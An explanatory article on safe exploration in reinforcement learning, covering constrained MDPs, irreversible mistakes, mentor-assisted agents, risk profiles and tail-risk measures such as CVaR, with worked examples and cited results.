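# Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Known Risks and Deterministic Simulators

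## Exploration, risk and simulation: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. It acts on an environment (a game, a robot arm, a chemical plant), receives a numerical score for what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a higher score. Nobody has to show it the right action, but it also tries wrong ones. A safety-critical environment is one in which some actions can cause serious or irreversible harm, such as wrecking a machine or injuring a person. Safe exploration means learning by trial while keeping harm within a stated limit, both during learning and afterwards. Advance knowledge of the dangers can help with this, as can a simulator in which mistakes hurt nobody.

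### The agent and its environment

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The environment then moves to a next state and returns a reward, a single number. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

For example, the state of a cart on a track is a position x and a speed v, both whole numbers, with v between 0 and 3. An action changes v by −1, 0 or +1, keeping it within that range, and then x increases by the new v. If a cart at x = 2 with v = 1 speeds up, v becomes 2 and the cart moves to x = 4. The track ends in a drop, so reaching x = 10 or more is fatal.

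A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a mapping from states to probabilities over actions, so a policy can be random. In a given state, it might brake with probability 0.7 and coast with probability 0.3. The agent tries to maximise the return, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines as the expected sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to the return.

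At the start, the agent does not know which actions lead to high reward. If it always took the action that looked best so far, it could settle early on a mediocre one and never discover a better one. It therefore has to explore, which means taking actions that currently look worse in order to learn what they do. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy exploration. With probability epsilon, say 0.1, the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one it rates highest. García and Fernández describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". This is true of epsilon-greedy, because the random draw gives a disastrous action the same chance as a harmless one.

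Transitions are deterministic if a state and an action always lead to the same next state, as with the cart, and random if they can lead to several. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies deterministic environments in which the agent doesn't know the transition function and has to learn it. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) studies random transitions, modeled as a fixed function with Gaussian noise added to its output. In a deterministic environment, a given sequence of actions from a given state either always ends in harm or never does. Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so with it a safety guarantee has to be about probabilities or averages.

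### Separating cost from reward

The obvious way to discourage an agent from causing harm is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever harm occurs. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, 2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei object that a designer cannot check in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large. They proposed that the field standardise on measuring harm separately from reward.

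The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose theory Eitan Altman set out in 1999, does this. At each step the environment returns a cost as well as a reward, and the problem becomes:

maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

subject to E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, E is the average over the randomness in the policy and the environment, and d is the cost limit. The agent searches for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected discounted cost is at most d. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit. For the cart, a natural cost is 1 on the step that takes it over the edge and 0 on every other step.

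A good optimiser will incur as much cost as the limit permits if that increases reward. Suppose a one-step problem offers a harmless action with no reward and a risky action with reward 1 and cost 1, and the limit d is 0.3. The best policy takes the risky action 30% of the time. Kushwaha and colleagues note, following Altman, that the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to be random.

The limit d applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still do great damage on rare occasions. Discounting also reduces the weight of late harm. With γ = 0.95, a cost of 1 at step 100 adds only 0.006 to the total. The limit must also be on the same scale as the sum it limits. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) makes this point because many test tasks state the limit as a plain, undiscounted sum over an episode (one run from start to finish). For example, with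 a limit of 25, a cost of 0 or 1 per step, and γ = 0.99, an agent that incurs the cost on a quarter of all steps just meets the limit under the discounted formula. If the limit instead applies to the plain sum over 1,000 steps, the agent can incur the cost on only one step in forty.

When a limit on average cost is too lax, stricter constraints can be used. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability that total cost exceeds a set level, and limits on the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes. The strictest constraints must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot's torque limit, since exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware.

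### Harm during learning and harm afterwards

The CMDP formula constrains only the policy that solves it. An agent that learns by trial goes through many policies before reaching that one, and if it learns in the real world, it tries them all there. García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety during learning and safety during deployment are very different requirements, since a policy may be safe to deploy even if the agent crashed ten thousand times while learning it.

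Wendl and colleagues state the harder demand formally. They number the policies that the agent uses in successive learning episodes and require the expected cost of each one to stay within d. Early policies may earn poor reward, but they must still meet this limit. Yang and colleagues regard this as the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general. The cost of the final policy and the cost during training also need separate measurement, because an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting both, with the second averaged over the whole of training.

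A limit on every episode still lets the total grow, because a thousand episodes that each stay within d may add up to a thousand times d. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the same point with probabilities in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots. The chance of at least one violation over many rounds is at most the sum of the chances for each round, so a thousand rounds at 0.1% each give a bound of 100%, which provides no assurance. They add that physical risk also builds up during trials whose results the robot discards, and while it recovers or resets.

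### Risk profiles

An agent needs prior knowledge to stay within a limit from the first episode. Yang and colleagues argue that safe exploration is almost impossible without a model of the environment, because the agent can discover an unsafe transition only by making it. The risk profile is the part of this prior knowledge that describes which states and actions can cause harm, how severe the harm is and how likely it is.

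The term "known risks" covers several representations of the same knowledge. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, partly attribute the field's lack of systematic understanding to the diversity of its constraint representations. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) uses a cost function and a limit on that cost. Yang and colleagues use a constraint function h, which is zero or negative in every acceptable state. *Guardian* (2025) uses a yes-or-no test on each state-action pair instead of penalties and costs. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, use a safety function that rates how safe an action is in a given state.

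These objects carry different information. The first two can easily represent the cart's drop, as a cost of 1 at x ≥ 10 or as h = x − 9. Unlike a yes-or-no test, a cost can also express that one accident is ten times worse than another. A test on actions already includes some knowledge of their consequences, whereas a constraint on states doesn't specify which actions lead to the forbidden states. To work that out, the agent needs the dynamics, the rules by which states change. In the cart example, the risk profile specifies that x ≥ 10 is fatal, and the dynamics specify that x grows by v. The cart's safe set, the states from which some sequence of actions avoids the drop forever, depends on both.

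In this literature, "risk" can also mean the spread of the return, as it does in investing. García and Fernández found many works that use the word this way. A policy with steady returns can still be dangerous, so from here on "risk" means risk of harm.

### Fidelity and determinism

An agent that trains in a simulator can crash without causing physical damage. Yang and colleagues say that training in a high-fidelity simulator removes the need for safe exploration, but add that perfect simulators are rarely available for robots or self-driving cars. Two easily confused properties of a simulator matter here.

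Fidelity is how closely the simulator's behaviour matches the real system's. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the real system does. A deterministic simulator gives the same result every time for the same state, action and random seed. The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and it determines every "random" draw that follows. A glossary from NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, contrasts deterministic models with stochastic ones, which include chance. However, software can run a stochastic model repeatably if the seed is fixed. A simulated gust of wind then strikes at the same moment in every rerun unless the seed changes.

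Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, compare the two properties to precision and accuracy in manufacturing. Precision is how far repeated outputs scatter, and accuracy is how far their average lies from the true value. They repeated identical scenes of cars and pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine, and found positions up to 59 cm from the mean. They considered 1 cm acceptable for testing vehicles in town, and CARLA stayed within that limit only when the computer ran at no more than 75% load and each run stopped at the first collision. Rounding errors alone do not explain the variation, because the same program on the same hardware rounds the same way each time if it executes in the same order. Parallel processing can change that order. Setting a random seed does not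 guarantee repeatable results either. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, a 2026 paper on testing software-controlled machines, reports significant non-determinism in commonly used simulators that are in theory repeatable.

A simulator can be close to reality and still give different results when a run is repeated. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) built a detailed model of a driverless race car and compared it with data from a lap at Monza, where the car reached 267 km/h. They compared the car's largest sideways error from its planned line. The best run came within 2.7% of the real figure, while several simplified models were off by more than 40% on average. But thirty runs with identical settings gave scattered results, even without simulated sensor noise,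 because parts of the software were not synchronized and one of the solvers was non-deterministic.

Conversely, a simulator can be deterministic but inaccurate. If a program applies the cart's rules, but the real cart has worn brakes that those rules don't account for, the program makes the same error on every run, so rerunning it will not reveal the error.

A simulator's fidelity also varies with the situation. Sagmeister and colleagues made a version of their model with 10% less tyre grip. In gentle driving, this version stayed closer to the full model than any other variant did, but near the limit of the car's grip its error was more than 18 times that of any simplified model. A simulator tested only in calm conditions may therefore be inaccurate in dangerous ones.

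### Where the problem came from

Hans and colleagues, several of whom worked at Siemens, addressed safe exploration for industrial plants in 2008. Simulations had shown that reinforcement learning could optimise such systems, but they worried about what would happen when an agent experimented on a real one. They called a transition fatal if its reward fell below a set threshold. A state was supercritical if no policy starting there could guarantee avoiding a fatal transition, and critical if a fatal transition could still be avoided but at least one available action was fatal or led to a supercritical state. All other states were safe. Exploration had to start in a safe state, and a backup policy (called a fallback policy here) had to be able to return the system from a critical state to a safe one. An existing plant often has a controller that can do this.

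Their test case was a much simplified gas turbine with two variables, fuel and "humming", a vibration in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. The task was difficult because many states with a good current reward were already supercritical. The agent started from a safe state and widened the explored area level by level. In both experiments it covered large parts of the state space without a fatal transition.

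Eight years later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named safe exploration as one of five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They observed that engineers could often avoid danger by hard-coding a response, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it came too near the ground. This works when there are few possible failures and the designers know them all. For harder cases they listed six approaches. An agent could optimise something more cautious than average reward, such as its worst-case reward. It could learn from expert demonstrations and so explore less. In simulated exploration, it would encounter dangers in a simulator first and then act more conservatively in the real world, though they thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary. In bounded exploration, it would move freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited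 or recoverable harm, as a quadcopter can when it is well above the ground. It could also limit itself to actions from which a trusted policy can recover, so that a dive is acceptable if that policy can pull out in time. Finally, a person could check doubtful actions, if there were not too many and they did not come too fast.

Later work has tended to combine these. Wendl and colleagues' method uses a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on old data, that takes over in the real world whenever the learner's next action might break the cost limit. The learner tries bolder actions in a model that it builds from its own experience.

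## Why unrestricted exploration fails when mistakes are irreversible

All of these approaches limit what an agent may try, but standard exploration does not, because the theory behind it depends on trying everything. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate of the return for every action in every state and corrects it after each try. The proof that these estimates converge to the true values assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, so a real cart would have to go over the edge repeatedly.

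### The ergodicity assumption

An agent can repeat an experiment indefinitely only if it can get back to where it started. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call an environment ergodic if some policy leads from any state to any other, which informally means that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They object that papers on exploration treat ergodicity as a harmless technicality, although few practical problems of interest satisfy it. R-MAX, a well-known exploration algorithm, relies heavily on ergodicity. It plans as if every poorly known transition gave the highest possible reward, so the agent heads for whatever it has not tried. In an ergodic environment, the agent only loses time by doing this.

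The cart's track is not ergodic because no policy brings the cart back from the bottom of the drop. The cart also has no reverse gear, so it can't return from x = 5 to x = 2, though that does no harm.

Ergodicity is one of several assumptions that make every error recoverable, and *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) lists the others. In bandit problems, where actions have no lasting effect on the environment, bounded rewards are enough, because no single choice can then lose more than a fixed amount of reward. Proofs for Markov decision processes usually also assume either ergodicity or a reset after every episode.

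Without such an assumption, random exploration soon kills the agent. Suppose 10% of its actions are random, one random action in 1,000 is fatal, and all its other actions are safe. Each step is fatal with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The chance of surviving 100,000 steps is (1 − 0.0001)^100,000, which is about e^−10, or 1 in 22,000. The average lifetime is 10,000 steps, or less than 17 minutes at ten actions a second.

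Exploring less over time does not solve this. If the agent takes a random action at step t with probability 1/t, it has a 99% chance of surviving 100,000 steps, but it takes only about 12 random actions in that time. It is also certain to take the fatal action eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the sum is finite and the agent has a 99.8% chance of surviving forever, but it takes an average of fewer than two random actions in total, and the convergence proof no longer applies.

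### Why a penalty comes too late

A large penalty for accidents does not help by itself, because the agent learns about the penalty by having an accident. Suppose the cart's agent uses Q-learning, all its estimates start at zero, and its only reward is −1,000,000 for going over the edge. At x = 7 with v = 2, the cart must brake at once. If it coasts, it reaches x = 9 still at v = 2, where every available action sends it over the edge.

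The agent's initial estimates don't reflect this. It values a state by the highest estimate among its actions, and untried actions have an estimate of zero. It must therefore go over the edge from x = 9 three times, once with each action, before that state's value falls below zero. Its estimate for coasting at x = 7 begins to fall only when it coasts into the state a fourth time, and that cart is lost too. With a penalty of −1, the agent would have learned the same thing and still lost four carts.

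To prevent an irreversible accident, a penalty has to come from something other than the accident itself. In Human Intervention RL (Saunders et al., 2018), a person blocks the catastrophic action and the agent receives a negative reward for choosing it. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, put the penalty into the agent's prior beliefs instead. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out assigning some probability to a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it can tell, a great deal to lose, so it is deterred without ever having to experience −L. However, such an agent does not explore on its own initiative, so it needs someone to explore for it.

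### Two worlds that look the same

Even a more intelligent agent could not work out from its own experience which untried action is fatal. Suppose an agent can wait or press one of two buttons. In world A, the left button is fatal and the right one gives high reward forever, while in world B the effects are swapped. Until the agent presses a button, it observes the same things in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both.

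Let p be the probability that the first button the agent presses is the left one, and q the probability that it is the right one. The agent dies with probability at least p in world A and at least q in world B. To keep both risks below 1%, p + q must be below 2%, so more than 98% of the time the agent presses neither button and never finds the reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a version without the option to wait, called the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which the agent has at least a 50% chance of disaster in one of the two worlds.

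Liaw and Plaut prove a related result for an agent that can always abstain. At each of T steps, the agent either does nothing, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy in a situation at distance T from anything familiar. Each commitment earns 1 in the good world and 1 − LT in the bad one, where L limits how fast rewards can fall with distance. An agent that never commits forgoes T in the good world, and an agent that commits even once loses LT − 1 in the bad one. Either way, the loss grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per step never shrinks to zero.

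By this argument, no guarantee can cover both worlds. But if a designer's prior knowledge gives good reason to think world A is a thousand times more likely than world B, the agent can press the right-hand button and accept a small risk.

### Agents that try everything

Pursuing asymptotic optimality is dangerous, even though it is a weaker goal than learning safely. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. Over time, such an agent's expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. This goal is weak because even an agent stuck in a trap meets it once nothing it could do would increase its expected reward.

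They proved that, with probability 1, such an agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. They call an agent incapacitated if, after some point, it no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause its own destruction with even a small fixed probability. They argue that this would be a huge loss of capacity for an advanced agent in the real world.

The proof starts from any behaviour that the agent has endless opportunities to try, such as taking ten steps at full speed. For any number n, there is a computable environment that matches the true one until the agent has tried the behaviour n times, and then gives the maximum reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent must also do well in that environment, which it can't distinguish from the true one before the nth try. So it can't stop after any finite number of tries. If each try destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its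 chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)^k, which goes to zero as k grows.

The theorem assumes that the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring. It also covers only agents that can't exclude any computable environment in advance. It gives no time limit, so an agent might run for a thousand years before an irreversible mistake. The theorem is therefore an argument against asymptotic optimality as a design goal, but it can't be used to forecast what will happen to a particular robot.

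An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up that goal. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the date never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile. But if a try at step 100 fails, the probability that the action will never give a reward is 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. A Bayesian agent then stops exploring, which may be a mistake. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given their theorem.

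### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel imposed ergodicity on the agent's behaviour instead of assuming it. They call a policy δ-safe if, when a recall signal arrives, the agent can still get home with probability at least δ using a single return policy across all possible worlds. If the way home is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another, the agent isn't safe just because a way exists in both.

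Even deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. The proof turns a 3SAT formula into a map on which a way home can exist only if some assignment of true and false values satisfies the formula. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, so Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter constraint that is easier to compute. Their algorithm plans with the average of the possible dynamics and subtracts a penalty wherever the dynamics are uncertain. It first finds the best return policy, then solves a CMDP to find the best exploration policy that keeps the return likely enough. Every policy that meets this constraint is δ-safe, but the constraint also excludes some safe ones.

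They tested it on a simulated Mars rover in a real landscape of 2 km by 1 km. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees or less, so a crater could trap it. They measured how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps by the reduction in the entropy (uncertainty) of its height map.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
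| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the cautious rovers, those with stricter requirements learned less, and safe exploration was impossible with a required probability of 1. Without the penalty for uncertainty, a rover that used only the average dynamics did as badly as the unrestricted one, even at a required probability of 0.98.

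Safe exploration is easier in deterministic environments. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents an algorithm that provides similar guarantees with less computation for deterministic problems with finitely many states and a starting set known to be safe.

But an action can be safe even if the agent can't return from it. The cart can't reverse, so a rule that it must always be able to get home would forbid it to move at all. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that their framework can instead limit the probability of leaving a predefined safe set, which would let the cart roll forward if someone knows the safe set.

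### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a mentor, a person or a trusted program that takes over when the agent would otherwise explore. Their agent, Mentee, hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They proved that the probability of handing over falls to zero and that Mentee eventually collects at least as much reward as its mentor. In a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of being a permanent trap, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee explores safely, but its overall safety is not guaranteed, because it can still generalise badly and destroy itself while taking the actions it estimates to be best.

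Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) bounded the chance of catastrophe itself in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do. They first proved that an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. This is because the right action may differ between many small regions of the input space, most of which the agent never asks about.

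The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy also belongs to a class simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, and if an action that the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent then follows what it has learned in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. Over T steps, its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe falls short of the mentor's by at most a constant times T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). As T grows, both the shortfall and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks go to zero.

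In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this to earning reward in environments with irreversible transitions and no resets. Over T steps, the shortfall in total reward and the number of questions both grow at most roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this allows about 32,000 questions in a million steps (3%) with n = 1, and about 530,000 (53%) with n = 10. Reducing the rate to 1% takes 10^8 steps with n = 1 and 10^44 with n = 10. These are upper limits, and a real agent could do better, especially if it started with recorded examples. But the algorithm also needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

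Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has no such dependence on dimension. It hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value drops below a threshold, and also at random with decreasing frequency. Its reward falls short of the best mentor's by more than a small margin on only about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. They also proved that its own policy never triggers a kind of event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has already triggered one. The mentor only has to know a safe action, not recognise every dangerous one. But the agent is an idealisation that nobody can compute exactly, and it becomes independent of mentors slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the schedule in their theorem still leaves a mentor in control about 70% of the time after a million steps.

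### When mistakes are affordable

Many mistakes do little harm, and too much caution causes problems too. García and Fernández describe a variant of Q-learning that rates each action by the worst result it has led to. When Gaskett tested this variant in 2003 in a world with a cliff and random transitions, it showed "extreme pessimism". If a gust of wind can push the agent off the cliff from anywhere, every path has the same worst case, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

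Exploration that ignores risk is reasonable when a reset undoes all damage, as in a game or a simulator, or when every state remains reachable and each loss is small. For example, wrecking four toy carts may be acceptable if the agent learns a good policy. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children, where parents try to arrange things so that a child may break an arm but not a neck.

Capping the loss at each step does not make mistakes recoverable if the agent can fall into a trap that imposes that loss forever. If losses have no cap, even one blind try may do too much harm. Liaw and Plaut give an example in which very unfamiliar situations are rare, but the possible loss grows so fast with unfamiliarity that always acting on the first step, however unfamiliar the situation, has an infinite expected loss. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations,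 and its average loss per step goes to zero if the situations are all drawn from one fixed distribution.

Whether a mistake is recoverable can also depend on where the machine is. While the cart is at x = 3 or less, no single action can make failure unavoidable. Even at full speed, it reaches at most x = 6, and from there it can brake to a stop by x = 9. An agent that knows this can try any action at the start of the track and only needs to be careful later.

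### Knowledge that breaks the impasse

The two-worlds argument depends on the worlds looking identical until the agent makes the fatal choice. The most direct remedy is to give the agent a risk profile that identifies the fatal action in advance. Liaw and Plaut point out that an agent with full knowledge of the safety constraint does not need to learn when to hold back.

If the profile is incomplete, a trusted fallback policy can still allow some exploration. Suppose the limit on average cost per episode is 0.3, the fallback policy averages 0.1, and no episode can exceed 1. The agent can then explore freely in up to 22% of episodes, since 0.22 × 1 + 0.78 × 0.1 is just under 0.3. If the fallback policy averages 0.29, the share drops to 1.4%. This works only if the bound on cost holds and the environment resets after a bad episode, so it does not suit a plant that an explosion would destroy.

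Knowing how danger varies between situations also helps, because the agent can then learn about a state before entering it. Moldovan and Abbeel consider this critical for safety, and their rover could measure the height of ground it had not yet reached. Smoothness, the assumption that similar situations carry similar risks, also lets the agent learn about states in advance. This assumption fails at a sharp boundary such as the edge of the track, where x = 9 is harmless and x = 10 is fatal, unless the agent's description of the situation already marks the edge.

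## What a risk profile contains and where it comes from

A designer can mark the edge of the cart's track in several ways. The simplest is to list the forbidden states. If F is the set of states that count as harm, the requirement is:

sₜ ∉ F at every step t

For the cart, F contains every state with x ≥ 10. Wachi and colleagues note that robotics research often uses this form, usually in a softer version that limits the expected discounted number of visits to F. A list of forbidden states is easy to write and check, but it doesn't distinguish among permitted states or among forbidden ones, so x = 9 counts as just as safe as x = 0.

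A CMDP also represents severity, using a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d on the expected total cost. A forbidden set F is the special case in which the cost is 1 inside F and 0 outside. Wachi and colleagues also describe limits that must hold with certainty at each step, c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ dₜ. The limit dₜ can change over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

A signed margin measures how far a state is from the nearest hazard. It is positive in harmless states and zero or negative in harmful ones. For the cart, m(s) = 10 − x, and the requirement is:

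m(sₜ) > 0 at every step t

Unlike a list, a margin warns the agent before it reaches the hazard. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a small test of this idea. A robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island to a goal, and at every step the environment gives the agent its distance from the nearest water, counted in grid moves. One move changes that distance by at most 1, so an agent that used the number properly could move freely at a distance of 2 or more and would need to choose carefully only at 1.

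Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times, because neither algorithm had a way to use a safety constraint. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes an agent that received its distance from the water as part of its state. It learned to give low values to cells next to the water and high values to cells three moves away, and it found the best route. Without the distance, the agent became reluctant to explore and settled on a worse route. But even the agent that received the distance had to learn from penalties what it meant, so a risk profile can prevent the first accident only if the agent is designed to use it from the start.

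A margin can also be misleading if it leaves out part of the state. At x = 8, the cart's margin is 2 whatever its speed. At v = 2 it can still brake to a stop at x = 9, but at v = 3 it reaches x = 10 even if it brakes.

### A safety function that looks ahead

Hans and colleagues rated each action by what would follow it. Their safety function estimates the lowest reward that the plant would return if the agent took action a in state s and the backup policy controlled the plant from then on:

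R_min(s, a) = min(r₀, r₁, r₂, …)

The action is acceptable if this value is no lower than the threshold for a fatal transition, which is −1 in the gas turbine model. In that model, fuel f lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most 0.05 per step. At each step the humming h is multiplied by 2f, but it can't fall below f/5. The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², so extra fuel raises the reward until the humming becomes heavy.

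Suppose f = 0.9 and h = 3. The reward in this state is 2.9, which looks safe. If the backup policy now cuts fuel at every step, the humming keeps growing for a while because 2f is still above 1. The next three rewards are 1.9, 0.0 and −3.6, and the last is fatal. If the humming starts at its minimum of 0.18 instead, the same fuel cuts never produce a reward below 0.58. The safety function therefore rates the same action at the same fuel level very differently depending on the humming.

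Hans and colleagues thought that designers could rarely specify such a function in advance. Their agent learned it from the lowest reward that followed each action it tried, so the designer only had to supply the threshold and a backup policy. The function's ratings depend on the quality of the backup policy. When the researchers replaced a hand-written backup policy with one learned from 324 recorded steps, the agent rejected actions unnecessarily early and explored a smaller area.

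### The probability of ever failing

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define risk as the probability that a policy, starting from state s, ever reaches an error state:

ρ(s) = P( sₜ ∈ F for some t, given s₀ = s )

The agent maximises its return while keeping ρ(s) at or below a threshold ω that the user chooses. This is a special case of a CMDP in which reaching an error state has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so the expected undiscounted total cost equals the probability of failure.

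Geibel and Wysotzki preferred a risk threshold to a large negative reward because a penalty does not show how likely the resulting policy is to fail. They also thought that when lives are at stake, a chemical plant's yield and the cost of an explosion should not be combined in one number. Their algorithm first finds the policy with the lowest risk, then gradually increases the weight on reward until the risk in some state exceeds the threshold ω. They tested it on a 6 × 6 grid with error states along two sides, where 21% of moves went in the wrong direction and ω was 0.13. The policy with the highest return exceeded the threshold in two of the 25 non-error states, while the algorithm's policy exceeded it in none. Limiting risk sacrificed little return on this grid, since even the lowest-risk policy's return was only about 4% below the highest.

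This definition counts a failure once, however long it lasts, whereas a cost function can count it at every step. Wachi and colleagues use the following inequality to relate the two:

P( the agent ever enters F ) ≤ E[ number of steps spent in F ]

If a patient's blood sugar stays dangerously low for ten readings in a row, the right side counts ten harmful steps and the left side counts one failure. Limiting the expected number of harmful steps therefore also limits the probability of failure, which is much harder to constrain directly. However, this limit may rule out some acceptable policies.

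### Rare disasters and the worst episodes

Suppose policy A incurs a cost of 1 in every episode, while policy B incurs a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 and none in the others. Both average 1 per episode, so a limit of 1 on expected cost allows both, even if B's cost of 1,000 represents an explosion.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) separates them by averaging only the worst outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev developed methods for optimising it around 2000, and *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) traces its path from investment portfolios to reinforcement learning. For a fraction α of worst episodes, it is:

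CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) × the integral of q(u) from u = 1 − α to u = 1

Here C is the total cost of an episode, and q(u) is the smallest value c such that at least a fraction u of episodes have C ≤ c. With α = 1%, policy A has a CVaR of 1. For policy B, the worst 1% of 1,000 episodes consists of one with a cost of 1,000 and nine with a cost of 0, so the policy's CVaR is 100. Policy A would therefore meet a CVaR limit of 10, and policy B would exceed it.

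*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) equates the integral with a simpler expression, the average of all costs at or above q(1 − α). *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) gives this expression only for costs with a continuous distribution. The difference matters for B, where q(0.99) is 0, because the simpler expression then averages over every episode and gives 1, so the disaster is again hidden in the average.

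A related measure, value at risk (VaR), is q(1 − α) itself. Limiting VaR means limiting the probability that the total cost exceeds a set level. At 1%, A's VaR is 1 and B's is 0, so B looks safer by this measure. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that people in finance often prefer CVaR as a conservative bound on VaR.

Even with CVaR, someone has to choose α. B's CVaR is 10 over the worst 10% of episodes and 1,000 over the worst 0.1%. Someone also has to observe the bad episodes, or know about them from elsewhere. In a test of 100 episodes, there is a 90% chance that B's disaster never happens, and then B's measured average cost and CVaR are both zero. It takes about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the disaster at least once.

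Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, found large differences between average and worst-case cost in less extreme problems. Their simulated robots had to reach goals among hazards, with a limit of 25 on the total cost of an episode. On one task, policies trained with CPO, a standard algorithm for CMDPs, had an average cost of 19, but their worst 10% of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for about 73% of all the cost. None of the five algorithms tested on navigation tasks produced a policy whose worst 10% of episodes stayed within the limit.

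Where hazards were dense, return fell towards zero as the constraints tightened, but CVaR stayed above about 130. On simulated running robots, however, several methods brought CVaR under the limit and kept a good return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is possible when safe episodes with high return are common. A given algorithm may therefore fail to find a useful policy when a CVaR limit replaces a limit on the average.

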